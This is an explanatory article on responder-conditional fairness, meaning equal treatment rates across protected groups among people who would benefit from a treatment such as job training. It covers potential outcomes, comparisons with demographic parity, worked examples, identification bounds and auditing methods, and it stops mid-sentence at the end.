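# Responder-Conditional Fairness: Equal Treatment Rates Among People Who Would Benefit

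## Treatment effects, responders and measures of group parity

Responder-conditional fairness is a criterion for judging how an institution allocates a treatment among people from different social groups. The treatment might be a job-training course, a drug, a place in supported housing or a court order, and it would help some people but make no difference to others. An allocation satisfies the criterion if the people who would benefit receive the treatment at the same rate in every protected group, meaning every group defined by race, sex, age or another characteristic covered by discrimination law. Most of the literature on the criterion comes from research on algorithmic fairness, because agencies now often use statistical predictions to help choose recipients, but the same question arises when a caseworker decides without them.

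Suppose an employment office has 300 places on a training course and 1,000 unemployed applicants, of whom 600 are under 40 and 400 are older. The office wants to treat the two age groups equally. It could train 30 percent of each group, or 180 younger people and 120 older ones, regardless of whether the course would help them. Or it could aim to give older applicants who would find work only if trained the same chance of a place as younger applicants who would find work only if trained. This second aim depends on whether the course would make the difference for each applicant, which no file records. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, defined the second aim precisely and worked out how much one can learn about it from data. Their set-up rests on standard statistical theory.

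### Potential outcomes

Let Y record the outcome the office cares about, such as whether the applicant has a job six months later, with Y = 1 for a job and Y = 0 for none. Every applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the course and Y(0) without it. The effect of the course on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Let T = 1 for people who took the course and T = 0 for people who did not. The office's records contain Y(1) for people with T = 1 and Y(0) for people with T = 0. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect of the course on that person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

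The problem is mild in some settings. In Holland's example, a person who flicks a light switch off and on again can reasonably feel sure of having seen both outcomes, as long as the wiring has not changed in between. But a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot go back and spend the same year on the standard one. Likewise, an applicant who finishes a job training course has changed and cannot go back and spend those months without it.

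Holland also distinguished causes from attributes. In his account, a cause is something each person could have been exposed to or not, such as schooling, whereas an attribute is a property of the person, such as race or gender. In responder-conditional fairness, the treatment is the cause and the group is an attribute, so an auditor needs to estimate the effect of the treatment within each group but not the effect of belonging to a group.

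### Four types of person

With two potential outcomes that can each take two values, there are exactly four types of applicant.

| | No job without the course, Y(0) = 0 | Job without the course, Y(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Job with the course, Y(1) = 1** | Responder | Non-responder: employed either way |
| **No job with the course, Y(1) = 0** | Non-responder: unemployed either way | Anti-responder |

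The names come from Kallus and Zhou. A responder would be unemployed without the course but finds a job with it. An anti-responder would have found work but fails to because of the course, perhaps by sitting in a classroom while the vacancy was open. The course makes no difference to either kind of non-responder: one finds work with or without it, and the other stays unemployed either way. By definition, then, a place on the course can produce a gain only if a responder gets it.

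The gain here means a gain on the chosen outcome. Kallus and Zhou point out that a person may benefit from training in other ways, such as finding a job after a year when the program counts only jobs within six months, or gaining personal enrichment that no program counts. A non-responder at six months may be a responder at twelve. The choice of outcome and date therefore determines who the responders are, and two agencies with the same course and applicants could identify different responders without either making a mistake.

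*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993), a paper well known in econometrics, uses the same fourfold division as the table for experiments in which people do not always follow their assignment. Being assigned or encouraged to take the treatment corresponds to the table's treatment, and actually taking it corresponds to the table's outcome. Compliers take the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it, and correspond to responders. Defiers do the opposite of their assignment, and correspond to anti-responders. Always-takers and never-takers behave the same way under either assignment, and correspond to the two kinds of non-responder.

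Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, illustrates the division with a study of influenza vaccination in which researchers sent reminder letters to randomly chosen physicians. Among patients whose physicians got no letter, 18.9 percent were vaccinated anyway, and these are the always-takers. Among patients whose physicians got a letter, 69.2 percent were still not vaccinated, and these are the never-takers. If there are no defiers, the remaining 11.9 percent are compliers. This is a share of the whole sample, and the records do not identify individual compliers, because a vaccinated patient whose physician got a letter may be either a complier or an always-taker.

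### Expected benefit and what a trial reveals

Although types are hidden, averages over them need not be. Write X for the features that the office records about each applicant, such as education, work history and region. Among applicants with features x, let p01(x) be the share of responders and p10(x) the share of anti-responders, where the first digit gives the outcome without the course and the second the outcome with it. The effect Y(1) − Y(0) equals 1 for a responder, −1 for an anti-responder and 0 for everyone else, so the average effect among these applicants is

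τ(x) = p01(x) − p10(x).

This is the expected benefit, which statisticians also call the conditional average treatment effect. An office that wants its 300 places to lead to as many jobs as possible should rank applicants by τ(x) and fill the places from the top. Kallus and Zhou treat such policies as the natural ones to audit.

A randomized trial can estimate τ(x). Suppose a coin toss decides who among the applicants with features x takes the course. Then the trained and the untrained differ only by chance, so that the employment rate of the trained estimates the rate that all of these applicants would have had with the course, and the employment rate of the untrained does the same for going without. Hence

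τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X = x) − P(Y = 1 | T = 0, X = x),

and everything on the right-hand side is in the records. Without the coin toss the equation can fail. If caseworkers had sent their most employable clients on the course, the trained would find more jobs even if the course were useless.

Often there is no trial, so analysts use records of past decisions and assume what randomization would have secured. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, list the usual conditions. Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same recorded features, the decision to treat was as good as random with respect to their potential outcomes. It fails if, for instance, a caseworker relied on an applicant's demeanor at interview but didn't record it. Overlap means that people with each combination of features had some chance of being treated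 and some chance of not being treated. The remaining conditions are that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision actually made, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. A trial does not secure this last condition, and it may not hold in job training, since graduates of the same course may compete for the same vacancies.

Even if all of this holds, a trial large enough to eliminate sampling error still does not show who responds, or even how many people do. Two possible populations of 100 applicants who share the same features illustrate why.

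| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responders | 20 | 30 |
| Anti-responders | 0 | 10 |
| Employed either way | 50 | 40 |
| Unemployed either way | 30 | 20 |
| In work if all take the course | 70 | 70 |
| In work if none take it | 50 | 50 |

In both populations, a trial would find employment rates of 70 percent with the course and 50 percent without it, an expected benefit of 20 percentage points. Yet the second population has 1.5 times as many responders as the first, with the extra responders offset by people whom the course harms. The populations differ in how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired within each person, but a trial measures the two outcomes on different people. Assuming that the course harms nobody, known as monotonicity, would rule out the second population, but the trial data cannot confirm that assumption.

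Individual records don't identify responders either. A trained applicant with a job may be a responder or may have found work anyway, and an untrained applicant without a job may be a responder or somebody the course could not have helped. Expected benefit determines a person's type only at the extremes. For example, if τ(x) = 1, everyone with features x is a responder. But a value of zero fits both a course that does nothing and one that helps a third of its students and harms another third. Holland made the general point that when effects vary a lot from person to person, the average effect may be, for a given person, "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

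Many agencies use need as a stand-in for benefit, although the people most in need are not always those a service would help most. Liu and colleagues describe the US system that scores people claiming unemployment insurance from 1 to 20 by how likely they are to exhaust their benefits, or by how long they will probably stay on them. It requires those with high scores to attend employment services and training, for which capacity is limited. Black and colleagues studied such a system in 2003 and found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The table of types shows how this can happen. A good forecast of unemployment identifies the people in the left-hand column, with Y(0) = 0, which includes both responders and people who would be out of work even after the course. A high score therefore does not show that the course would help, although,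 as Liu and colleagues allow, there may be moral reasons to serve the worst-off first.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

The form of the criterion comes from work on classifiers, which are rules that sort people into two classes by predicting some yes-or-no fact about them. Let A be the protected group and D the decision, with D = 1 for a loan, an admission or a training place. The simplest measure is demographic parity, the requirement that the decision be statistically independent of the group:

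P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1).

Demographic parity requires treating the same share of each group, such as training 30 percent of younger applicants and 30 percent of older applicants. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to this measure and credited both to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor that lends to exactly the people who will repay violates it.

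Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people with the good outcome. In lending, Y = 1 stands for repayment, and equal opportunity holds when

P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of repayers who get a loan under the rule. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal lending rates among defaulters. A perfect predictor passes both tests because it lends to every repayer and no defaulter in each group.

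A college admissions example in Google's *Fairness*, a set of teaching pages on machine learning, illustrates how far the two measures can diverge. Of 80 majority and 20 minority applicants, 35 and 15 respectively are qualified. The college admits 14 majority and 6 minority students, all of them qualified, so a qualified student has a 40 percent chance of admission in either group and equal opportunity holds. Demographic parity fails because the overall admission rates are 17.5 percent for the majority and 30 percent for the minority. To achieve it with the same 20 places, the college would have to admit 16 majority and 4 minority students. A qualified majority student's chance of admission would then rise to about 46 percent, while a qualified minority student's would fall to about 27 percent.

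Hardt and colleagues also found a divergence in real data, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cutoff score for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify for loans than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. A lender would keep 92.8 percent of the profit it could make without a fairness constraint under equal opportunity, and 69.8 percent under demographic parity.

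All of these calculations require data on who is qualified or who repays. In the credit data, a person counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. This definition gives every person in the data a label, whether or not the lender under study would have approved them. The definition is disputable, and Hardt and colleagues warn that a target variable may be unreliable or biased.

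Job training data have no such column, and the recorded outcome, whether the person found work, is not a valid substitute. If the office trains a random half of Population 2 above, then on average 60 of the 100 applicants end up in work, and only 15 of those 60 are responders who took the course. Another 40 would have found work with or without the course, and the other 5 did not take the course but would have been harmed by it. Equal true positive rates on that label would mean equal access to training among people who found jobs, most of whom did not need the training.

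Kallus and Zhou use responder status, which equals 1 when Y(1) exceeds Y(0), as the label, in the role that repayment plays in lending. They compare the share of responders who get the treatment across groups. Lending data can also lack labels, because a lender that records only its own loans never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But a refused applicant cannot default on a loan that was never made, so only one potential outcome is unknown, and the lender could observe it by lending to everyone for a while. An employment office that trained everyone would observe Y(1) for all its applicants but still would not know Y(0) for any of them.

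## Equal treatment rates among responders compared with equal treatment rates overall

No office can list its responders, but the aim of treating them equally still has an exact definition. The responder treatment rate of group a is

t_a = P(D = 1 | Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0, A = a),

and responder-conditional parity holds when t_a is the same for every group a. This is Kallus and Zhou's counterpart of the true positive rate. An office that gives places to 75 percent of its younger responders and 75 percent of its older ones satisfies the criterion, whatever share of all younger and all older applicants it trains.

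The criterion is silent about everyone else. For them Kallus and Zhou define a companion measure, which is easiest to use here as a treatment rate (they report its complement, the true negative rate):

f_a = P(D = 1 | Y(1) ≤ Y(0), A = a).

The condition Y(1) ≤ Y(0) includes both kinds of non-responder as well as the anti-responders, so a high f_a may reflect places that make no difference, places that do harm, or both.

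Kallus and Zhou read a gap in t as unmet need, because responders in one group go without the course more often than responders in the other. A gap in f is harder to interpret. A place for a non-responder is only a cost to the agency, but the non-responder may still value it for other reasons. The group with the higher f then gets more of this extra value, which does nothing for the program's goal. Kallus and Zhou call this a "disparate benefit of the doubt" and expect it to cause resentment, because each such place could have gone to a responder. When the treatment is a benefit, they consider a gap in t more serious than a gap in f.

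In 2025, Liu and colleagues restated the responder treatment rate as an interventional true positive rate and called the difference P(D = 1 | Y(1) > Y(0), A = 1) − P(D = 1 | Y(1) > Y(0), A = 0) the "responder TPR disparity". Work on fair classification assumes that a person who would repay a loan merits it. Liu and colleagues' version makes it easier to see that the interventional rate instead assumes that a person who would improve with the treatment ought to get it. Whether benefit gives anyone such a claim is a separate moral question.

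### From responder rates to overall rates

Let q_a be the share of responders in group a. Everyone who gets the treatment either is a responder or is not, so the group's overall treatment rate is

P(D = 1 | A = a) = t_a·q_a + f_a·(1 − q_a).

Suppose that a policy satisfies responder-conditional parity and also has the same f in both groups. Subtracting one group's overall rate from the other's leaves

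overall gap = (t − f)(q_A − q_B).

So if one group has a larger share of responders, any policy that finds responders better than chance (t > f) will treat that group at a higher rate. Example 1 illustrates this with 1,000 people in each group.

| Example 1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Responders | 400 | 200 |
| Responders who get a place (75%) | 300 | 150 |
| Others | 600 | 800 |
| Others who get a place (10%) | 60 | 80 |
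| Overall treatment rate | 36% | 23% |

The gap of 13 percentage points is (0.75 − 0.10) × (0.40 − 0.20). Better targeting could widen it to 20 points, because a perfect policy, with t = 100% and f = 0, would train 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity, that a perfect predictor violates it, applies unchanged to treatments.

Now suppose a regulator requires unconditional parity, and the office adds 130 places for group B to bring its overall rate up to 36 percent. If B's responder treatment rate stays at 75 percent, all 130 places go to people who are not responders. The office then trains 210 of B's 800 non-responders, or 26.25 percent, against 10 percent in group A, and none of the extra places leads to a job. Even if the office could identify the 50 responders in B who still lack a place and train them all, the other 80 places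 would go to non-responders, and B's responder treatment rate would be 100 percent against A's 75.

The same thing happens with other numbers. If both groups have overall treatment rate r and responder treatment rate t, then the treatment rate among non-responders in group a is f_a = (r − t·q_a)/(1 − q_a), where q_a is the group's responder share. As long as t is greater than r, f_a falls as q_a rises. When responder shares differ, a policy can therefore equalize rates both among responders and overall only if it treats non-responders at a higher rate in the group with the smaller responder share. A fixed supply of places may make this impossible. In Example 1, unconditional parity would give each group 295 of the 590 places, but group A's responders already occupy 300. Their treatment rate would have to drop below 75 percent even if nobody else in group A got a place.

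### Equal overall rates, unequal access for responders

Example 2 shows that equal treatment rates overall do not guarantee equal treatment rates among responders, even when the groups have equal shares of responders. Each group again has 1,000 members, and one recorded feature, such as recent work experience, divides each group into two halves of 500. The course harms nobody, so the expected benefit in each half equals its share of responders. The office trains everyone whose expected benefit is above 45 percent.

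| Example 2 | Expected benefit | Responders | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, upper half | 60% | 300 | 500 |
| Group A, lower half | 20% | 100 | 0 |
| Group B, upper half | 50% | 250 | 500 |
| Group B, lower half | 30% | 150 | 0 |

Groups A and B each have 400 responders and 600 non-responders, and each gets 500 treatment places. The policy treats 300 of A's responders (75 percent) but only 250 of B's (62.5 percent), because 250 of B's places go to non-responders, compared with 200 of A's.

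The policy does not refer to group membership, and any two people with the same expected benefit get the same decision. The gap arises because the feature separates responders from others more sharply in group A than in group B. Kallus and Zhou make the general point that unequal rates can appear even when an agency knows the true expected benefit and applies an efficient cut-off to it. They consider this a problem because the agency usually chooses the features. If it had asked group B a more informative question, it might have found more of B's responders with the same number of places.

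Without collecting better data, the office can equalize treatment rates among responders by moving places between the groups. If it keeps the total at 1,000 and still takes people with the highest expected benefit first within each group, it has to give about 444 places to A and 556 to B, which reaches two-thirds of the responders in each. So in this population the office has to give up equal overall rates to get equal rates among responders, even though the same share of each group needs the course.

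Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, give an exact formula that covers both examples. In the notation used here it is

overall gap = q_A(t_A − t_B) + (1 − q_A)(f_A − f_B) + (q_A − q_B)(t_B − f_B).

They prove it for classifiers, with a recorded label in place of responder status. The proof requires only a yes-or-no fact that divides each group in two, so it also applies to responders. In Example 1, the first two terms are zero and the third is 13 points. In Example 2, the first two terms are +5 and −5 points, which cancel, and the third is zero.

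Rivas and Frank prove that this cancelling can conceal any gap in true positive rates, from −100 to +100 percentage points, when half of each group has the positive label and the overall rates are equal. At the extreme, a policy would train every responder and no one else in group A, and everyone except the responders in group B. Half of each group gets a place, so the policy passes a test of unconditional parity.

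Real policies are less extreme, but the two gaps still differ in practice. Rivas and Frank trained a small neural network to predict who earns more than $50,000 in a standard benchmark data set and to resist tampering with its inputs. On untampered data, it predicted high earnings for men more often than for women, by 18.3 percentage points overall and by 8.7 points among people who actually earned that much. When they trained it with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores, the overall gap fell to 10.0 points, but the gap among high earners became 8.7 points in women's favor. These are averages over three runs whose results varied by about 5 points, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

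*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of an early-warning system that flags students for support, reports a larger effect. One correction it examines sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the system flags about half of every group. With this correction, the true positive rate fell from 98.1 to 50.0 percent for international students and from 96.6 to 59.3 percent for female students. The labels in both studies are ordinary recorded outcomes, not responses to a treatment, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but cannot show how large the gap among responders would be in a real program.

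### When the two parities agree

A lottery equalizes treatment rates across groups both among responders and overall. If chance alone decides who gets a place, then t = f in each group, and both equal the overall rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier is random. In their running example, a bank preselects mortgage applications. Among 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repay on time, and among 2,000 young workers, 200 do. At the initial operating point, the bank preselects 30 percent of those who repay and 30 percent of those who do not, in both groups. The preselection rates are therefore equal across groups, both among those who repay and overall, but the bank does no better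 than chance at identifying who will repay.

Responder-conditional parity is less demanding than equalized odds because it lets f differ between groups. This is why the office in Example 1 could satisfy both parities by training 26.25 percent of B's other members.

If the groups have equal responder shares and equal rates among everyone else, the overall gap reduces to q(t_A − t_B), and one parity holds exactly when the other does. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reach a related conclusion from a stronger criterion, equal treatment rates within each of the four types. This criterion implies equal overall rates if each type makes up the same share of every group. They doubt that this condition often holds. Discrimination, they argue, ties race to social and economic circumstances that affect potential outcomes, even though belonging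 to a racial group does not in itself make a person respond differently. In most applications, then, an agency should expect that responder shares will differ and that satisfying one parity will not satisfy the other.

### When treatment is a burden

Many treatments leave non-responders worse off, though so far a place for a non-responder has counted only as a waste or as a small bonus for the person who gets it. A compulsory course takes up weeks that a person could have spent looking for work, and a drug that doesn't help may still have side effects.

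*Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which software agents start conversations for users of a dating platform. Some people welcome the contact and others do not. Exposure, the share of a group that the agents contact, corresponds to the overall treatment rate. Burden is the number of unwelcome contacts per member of the group. If people who welcome contact count as responders, burden is f(1 − q) rather than f, because it is averaged over the whole group, not just its unwilling members.

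The theorem concerns policies that make a fixed number of contacts and approach the most receptive members of each group first. Such policies can achieve both equal exposure and equal burden only if the people contacted in the two groups are equally receptive on average. This is because exposure minus burden is t·q, the number of welcome contacts per head, so if exposure and burden are both equal across the groups, welcome contacts per head must be equal too. There is no reason to expect this when one group is more receptive than the other.

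Leshchikova and colleagues measured the conflict using a survey of 2,499 users of a dating platform, in which women were 0.30 standard deviations less receptive than men. If the agents contact the most receptive 10 percent of each group, the less receptive group bears 1.69 times the burden per head. To equalize the burden, they would have to contact that group at only 70 percent of the other group's rate. The conflict eases as contact becomes more common, and the burden ratio falls to 1.13 when the agents contact 50 percent of each group. Equal exposure reduced welcome contacts by at most 2.3 percent compared with an unconstrained policy, so in this setting the platform is mainly choosing between two kinds of fairness, with little effect on efficiency.

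The same conflict appears in both worked examples. In Example 2, exposure is equal, but 250 people per 1,000 in group B take a course that does not help them, compared with 200 in group A. After the regulator's correction in Example 1, the figures are 210 in group B and 60 in group A.

The theorem depends on taking the most promising people first. In Example 2, the office could instead fill A's 500 places with 375 people from the upper half and 125 from the lower. It would then train 250 responders and 250 others in A, as in B, and so achieve unconditional parity, responder-conditional parity and equal burden. But it would be ignoring what it knows about group A. Fifty fewer of A's responders would be trained, and nobody in B would gain a place.

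### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Many people who object to an allocation are concerned about the outcomes for each group. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022) address this concern in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, using housing in Los Angeles County as an example. The county had more than 69,000 homeless people in 2022 and about 30,000 units of permanent housing. A committee of the county's homeless services authority reported in 2018 that Black people appeared to receive housing at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often than any other group.

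Jo and colleagues prove that parity in allocation and parity in outcomes rarely occur together. Both can hold only if the group that would do worse without housing gains more from it, and the extra gain, multiplied by the share of people housed, equals that group's initial disadvantage. This form of the condition applies when, within each group, who gets housing is unrelated to how much it helps them. If the policy targets people by benefit, the gains of those actually housed must offset the initial disadvantage. Either way, the policymaker does not control how the groups would fare without housing or how much housing helps them.

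Responder-conditional parity does not guarantee equal outcomes either. If the treatment harms nobody, the share of group a with a good outcome is P(Y(0) = 1 | A = a) + t_a·q_a. In Example 1, the course reaches the same share of responders in each group but raises employment by 30 percentage points in group A and 15 points in group B. The two groups would end up with equal employment rates only if B's rate had started 15 points higher. The regulator's 130 extra places would not help, because none of them goes to a responder.

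Jo and colleagues also criticize unconditional parity as a measure of allocation. The authority scores homeless people from 0 to 17 for vulnerability, and it could satisfy parity by housing equal shares of each racial group, even if it chose the least vulnerable people in each. Jo and colleagues suggest comparing people with the same score, and possibly the same expected benefit. This comparison resolves their objection about vulnerability, but it would not detect the problem in Example 2, where people with the same expected benefit already get the same decision.

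### The case for unconditional parity

One reason to prefer unconditional parity despite these weaknesses is that the treatment may be good in itself. If a training place brings a certificate, some structure to the week or an allowance, every applicant has an interest in getting one, and it is reasonable to compare how often each group does. On that view, the gap between 36 and 23 percent in Example 1 is itself the disparity, even though the course gets fewer members of group B into work.

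Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, base their version on a principle of equal treatment, under which access to social and economic opportunities should not depend on attributes such as race or sex. They extend the criterion to several treatments by requiring that each group have the same probability of receiving each one. When the only options are treatment and no treatment, they measure unfairness as the gap in overall treatment rates between groups.

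Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, defend a similar position called action fairness, which requires a policy to recommend treatments to all groups at the same rates. They distinguish it from value fairness, which concerns the outcomes of the treatments. They think action fairness suits a decision maker who wants to give everyone an equal opportunity to receive a beneficial treatment, and they note that the law often requires something like it, citing the equality article of the Swiss constitution. In their illustration, women benefit more from vocational training and men from computer courses, so a policy that maximizes employment sends all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses.

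The example supports unconditional parity less than it seems to. "Women benefit more from vocational training" is a statement about averages. Some women may be able to find work after a computer course but not after vocational training, and under this policy none of them gets the course, while every man in the same position does. The policy therefore violates responder-conditional parity too, and the women concerned might find this a more compelling objection than unequal headcounts. The two criteria would give different results only if no such women existed, or if the policy picked out these women and men equally well and there were fewer such women than men.

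A stronger argument starts from why a group responds less. Kallus and Zhou note that training may do less for one group because employers discriminate against its members. Suppose that group B in Example 1 has 200 responders but would have 400 if employers judged its trained members fairly. The office can satisfy responder-conditional parity and still give B 130 fewer places than A, so the employers' discrimination leads the office to give B less. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) raises a similar worry about classifiers: if the labels come from discriminatory judgments under an earlier system, a better score on a fairness measure does not show that anyone has received justice.

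Unconditional parity would give group B those 130 places, but it would not make employers hire the people who got them, so its value in this case depends on whether the course is worth having for other reasons. Not every difference in response is an injustice, either. Kallus and Zhou describe another possibility, in which members of one group tend to look for work in occupations where the obstacle is a lack of skills, so job-search help does little for them. They find this much less troubling. Telling the two explanations apart requires data on how the treatment works that few agencies collect, and a causal model that people may not agree on.

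Some researchers also question whether unconditional parity is equal treatment. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Mougan, Ferrara, Ruggieri and colleagues argue that it measures equal outcomes, meaning equal distributions of decisions, and that equal outcomes differ from equal treatment. To measure equal treatment, they would compare how much each feature contributes to the predictions for members of different groups. If they are right, a principle of equal treatment like the one Chen and colleagues invoke does not directly imply equal rates.

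The remaining argument for unconditional parity is practical. An auditor can check it from the records by counting who got the treatment in each group. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research center, observe that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the measure because it needs no ground truth. They still advise checking whether base rates differ between groups before relying on it. For a treatment, the corresponding check would compare the responder shares q_A and q_B, which even a perfect trial may not reveal.

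## Estimating treatment rates among responders who cannot be observed

The worked examples list the responders in each group, but an auditor has at best the results of a trial, which can only narrow the share of responders to a range. Suppose that 50 percent of a group would find work with the course and 30 percent without it. If the course harms nobody, responders make up 20 percent of the group, the difference between the two rates. At the other extreme, the course prevents all of the 30 percent who would have found work without it from finding work, so the 50 percent who find work with it are all responders. The same trial results fit any responder share between 20 and 50 percent, depending on how many people the course harms.

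Let m1 be a group's success rate if all its members get the treatment, and m0 its success rate if none do. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the responder share is at least m1 − m0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of m1 and 1 − m0. Only further data or assumptions can narrow this range.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show how further data can do so, using an invented example of a drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 49 percent of patients survive with the drug and 21 percent without it, and these rates are the same for men and women. In a later survey of patients who choose for themselves, 70 percent of each sex take the drug. Among the men, 70 percent of both takers and non-takers survive. Among the women, 27 percent of takers and 70 percent of non-takers survive.

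Since 70 percent of men survive when they choose whether to take the drug, but only 21 percent would survive if none took it, at least 49 percent of men owe their survival to it. The share can't be higher, because only 49 percent survive when every man takes the drug. So 49 percent of men are responders, and since the average effect is only 28 points, the drug must kill another 21 percent. Among women, a responder who took the drug survived and a responder who avoided it died, so all the responders are among the takers who survived (18.9 percent of women) and the avoiders who died (9 percent). Responders therefore make up at most 27.9 percent of women, which is also the minimum consistent with the trial, so the drug harms no women. Mueller and Pearl chose the figures so that each range narrows to a single value. Real surveys would usually leave a range, though a narrower one, and the method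 assumes that a patient responds to the drug in the same way inside and outside a trial.

### Why the trial data do not fix the responder treatment rate

Kallus and Zhou prove that neither the responder treatment rate t_a nor its difference between groups is identifiable in general, so different values are compatible with the same distribution of data. For people with given features, a trial determines the success rate without treatment, p10 + p11, and the success rate with treatment, p01 + p11, where p11 is the share who succeed either way. But t_a depends on p01, the share who succeed only with treatment, and p01 can rise without changing either sum if p10 rises and p11 falls by the same amount.

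Their proof uses a population in which a yes-or-no feature divides each group into equal halves and the policy treats only the upper half. The responder treatment rate is then the share of all responders who are in the upper half. Suppose the success rates in every half are 50 percent with treatment and 30 percent without. Each half can contain anywhere from 20 to 50 percent responders, so t_a can range from 20/70 (29 percent) to 50/70 (71 percent). The pairing of outcomes in group A doesn't constrain the pairing in group B, so one group could be at 29 percent and the other at 71 percent even though their trial records look identical.

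A larger trial would not reveal the share of responders, although better features might. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that even infinite data reveal the share of people harmed by a change in treatment only in degenerate cases, where the features of nearly everyone affected fully predict the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it. The responder share equals the share harmed plus the average effect, so the same condition applies to it. For instance, if nobody with certain features finds work without the course, everyone with those features who finds work after it is a responder.

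### Monotonicity and the attainable gain

Kallus and Zhou address this problem by assuming monotonicity, meaning that Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for everyone. This rules out anti-responders, so the expected benefit τ(x) equals the share of responders among people with features x. An applicant with an expected benefit of 30 percent then has a 30 percent chance of being a responder.

The formula for t_a follows in three steps. By the definition of a conditional probability,

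t_a = P(D = 1 and responder | A = a) / P(responder | A = a).

The denominator is the group's responder share, which is the average of τ over its members, E[τ | A = a]. For the numerator, the policy decides from recorded features alone, so it treats either all or none of the people with the same features. Where it treats them, a share τ of them are treated responders, and where it does not, none are. The average over the group is E[τD | A = a], and so

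t_a = E[τD | A = a] / E[τ | A = a].

Every quantity on the right is an average that a trial can estimate. The same reasoning gives the treatment rate among everyone else, f_a = E[(1 − τ)D | A = a] / E[1 − τ | A = a]. An auditor should estimate τ with group membership as an input even if the policy does not use it, because people with the same recorded features may respond differently in different groups.

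The ratio can also be interpreted without reference to responders, as the fraction of a group's attainable gain that the policy achieves. The numerator is how much the policy raises the group's success rate compared with treating no one. The denominator is how much treating everyone in the group would raise it, which under monotonicity is the largest gain the treatment could produce. Responder-conditional parity therefore means that this fraction is the same for every group, though the gains themselves may differ, as in Example 1.

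An auditor can estimate this ratio whether or not monotonicity holds. In the population with success rates of 50 and 30 percent in every half, the ratio is one half, because the policy treats half of each group and the expected benefit is the same throughout. If monotonicity holds, this ratio is also the treatment rate among responders, but without that assumption, that rate could be anywhere from 29 to 71 percent.

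Imai and Jiang express the formula as a treatment rate that weights each person by their probability of being a responder. An overall treatment rate weights everyone equally, so the two rates differ whenever a policy favors people with high or low expected benefit.

### Example 2 from trial data

Example 2 began with the number of responders in each half of each group. An auditor would begin with employment rates from a trial.

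| Example 2 | In work without the course | In work with the course | τ | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, upper half | 20% | 80% | 60% | Train |
| Group A, lower half | 20% | 40% | 20% | Do not train |
| Group B, upper half | 20% | 70% | 50% | Train |
| Group B, lower half | 20% | 50% | 30% | Do not train |

In group A, the policy raises employment by ½ × 60 = 30 percentage points, and training everyone would raise it by ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40 points. The responder treatment rate is therefore 30/40, or 75 percent. In group B, the gains are 25 and 40 points, so the rate is 62.5 percent. These match the rates found earlier by counting responders, but the auditor can calculate them without identifying any responders. If the course keeps some people from finding work they would otherwise have found, the true rates may be higher or lower than these estimates.

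An auditor would miss the disparity by sorting people into likely responders and others, and then comparing treatment rates only among the likely responders. In each group, at least half of the people in the upper half are responders, and fewer than half of those in the lower half are. An auditor who therefore counted everyone in the upper halves, and no one in the lower halves, as a responder would conclude that the policy reaches 100 percent of responders in both groups. This count leaves out the responders in the lower halves, whom the policy fails to reach.

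Predicting individual responders is useful for designing policies, and Kallus (2019), in *Classifying Treatment Responders Under Causal Effect Monotonicity*, developed methods for it. He starts with a trial in which a fair coin decides who gets the treatment. A record is a match if the person was treated and succeeded, or was untreated and failed. Every responder produces a match. Under monotonicity, a non-responder has the same outcome with or without treatment, so the coin produces a match only half of the time. A mismatch therefore proves that someone is not a responder, while a match is weak evidence that someone is. Kallus trains classifiers to predict matches and gives mismatches more weight, three times as much when false positives and false negatives count equally. In his simulations, the best of these classifiers identified responders more accurately than methods that first estimate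 τ and then apply a cut-off, especially when there were many features or few records.

### Auditing past decisions

The formula with τ and D suits a proposed policy because an auditor can compute what the policy would decide for each trial participant. Past decisions by caseworkers or judges, however, may rest on unrecorded information from an interview or a hearing. If that information made responders more likely to get the treatment than others with the same recorded features, multiplying τ by the treatment rate for those features would give the wrong number of treated responders.

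Imai and Jiang give a formula for past decisions. In their main example the treatment is detention and Y = 1 stands for a new crime, so monotonicity means that detention never causes one. With Y = 1 as the good outcome, their result becomes

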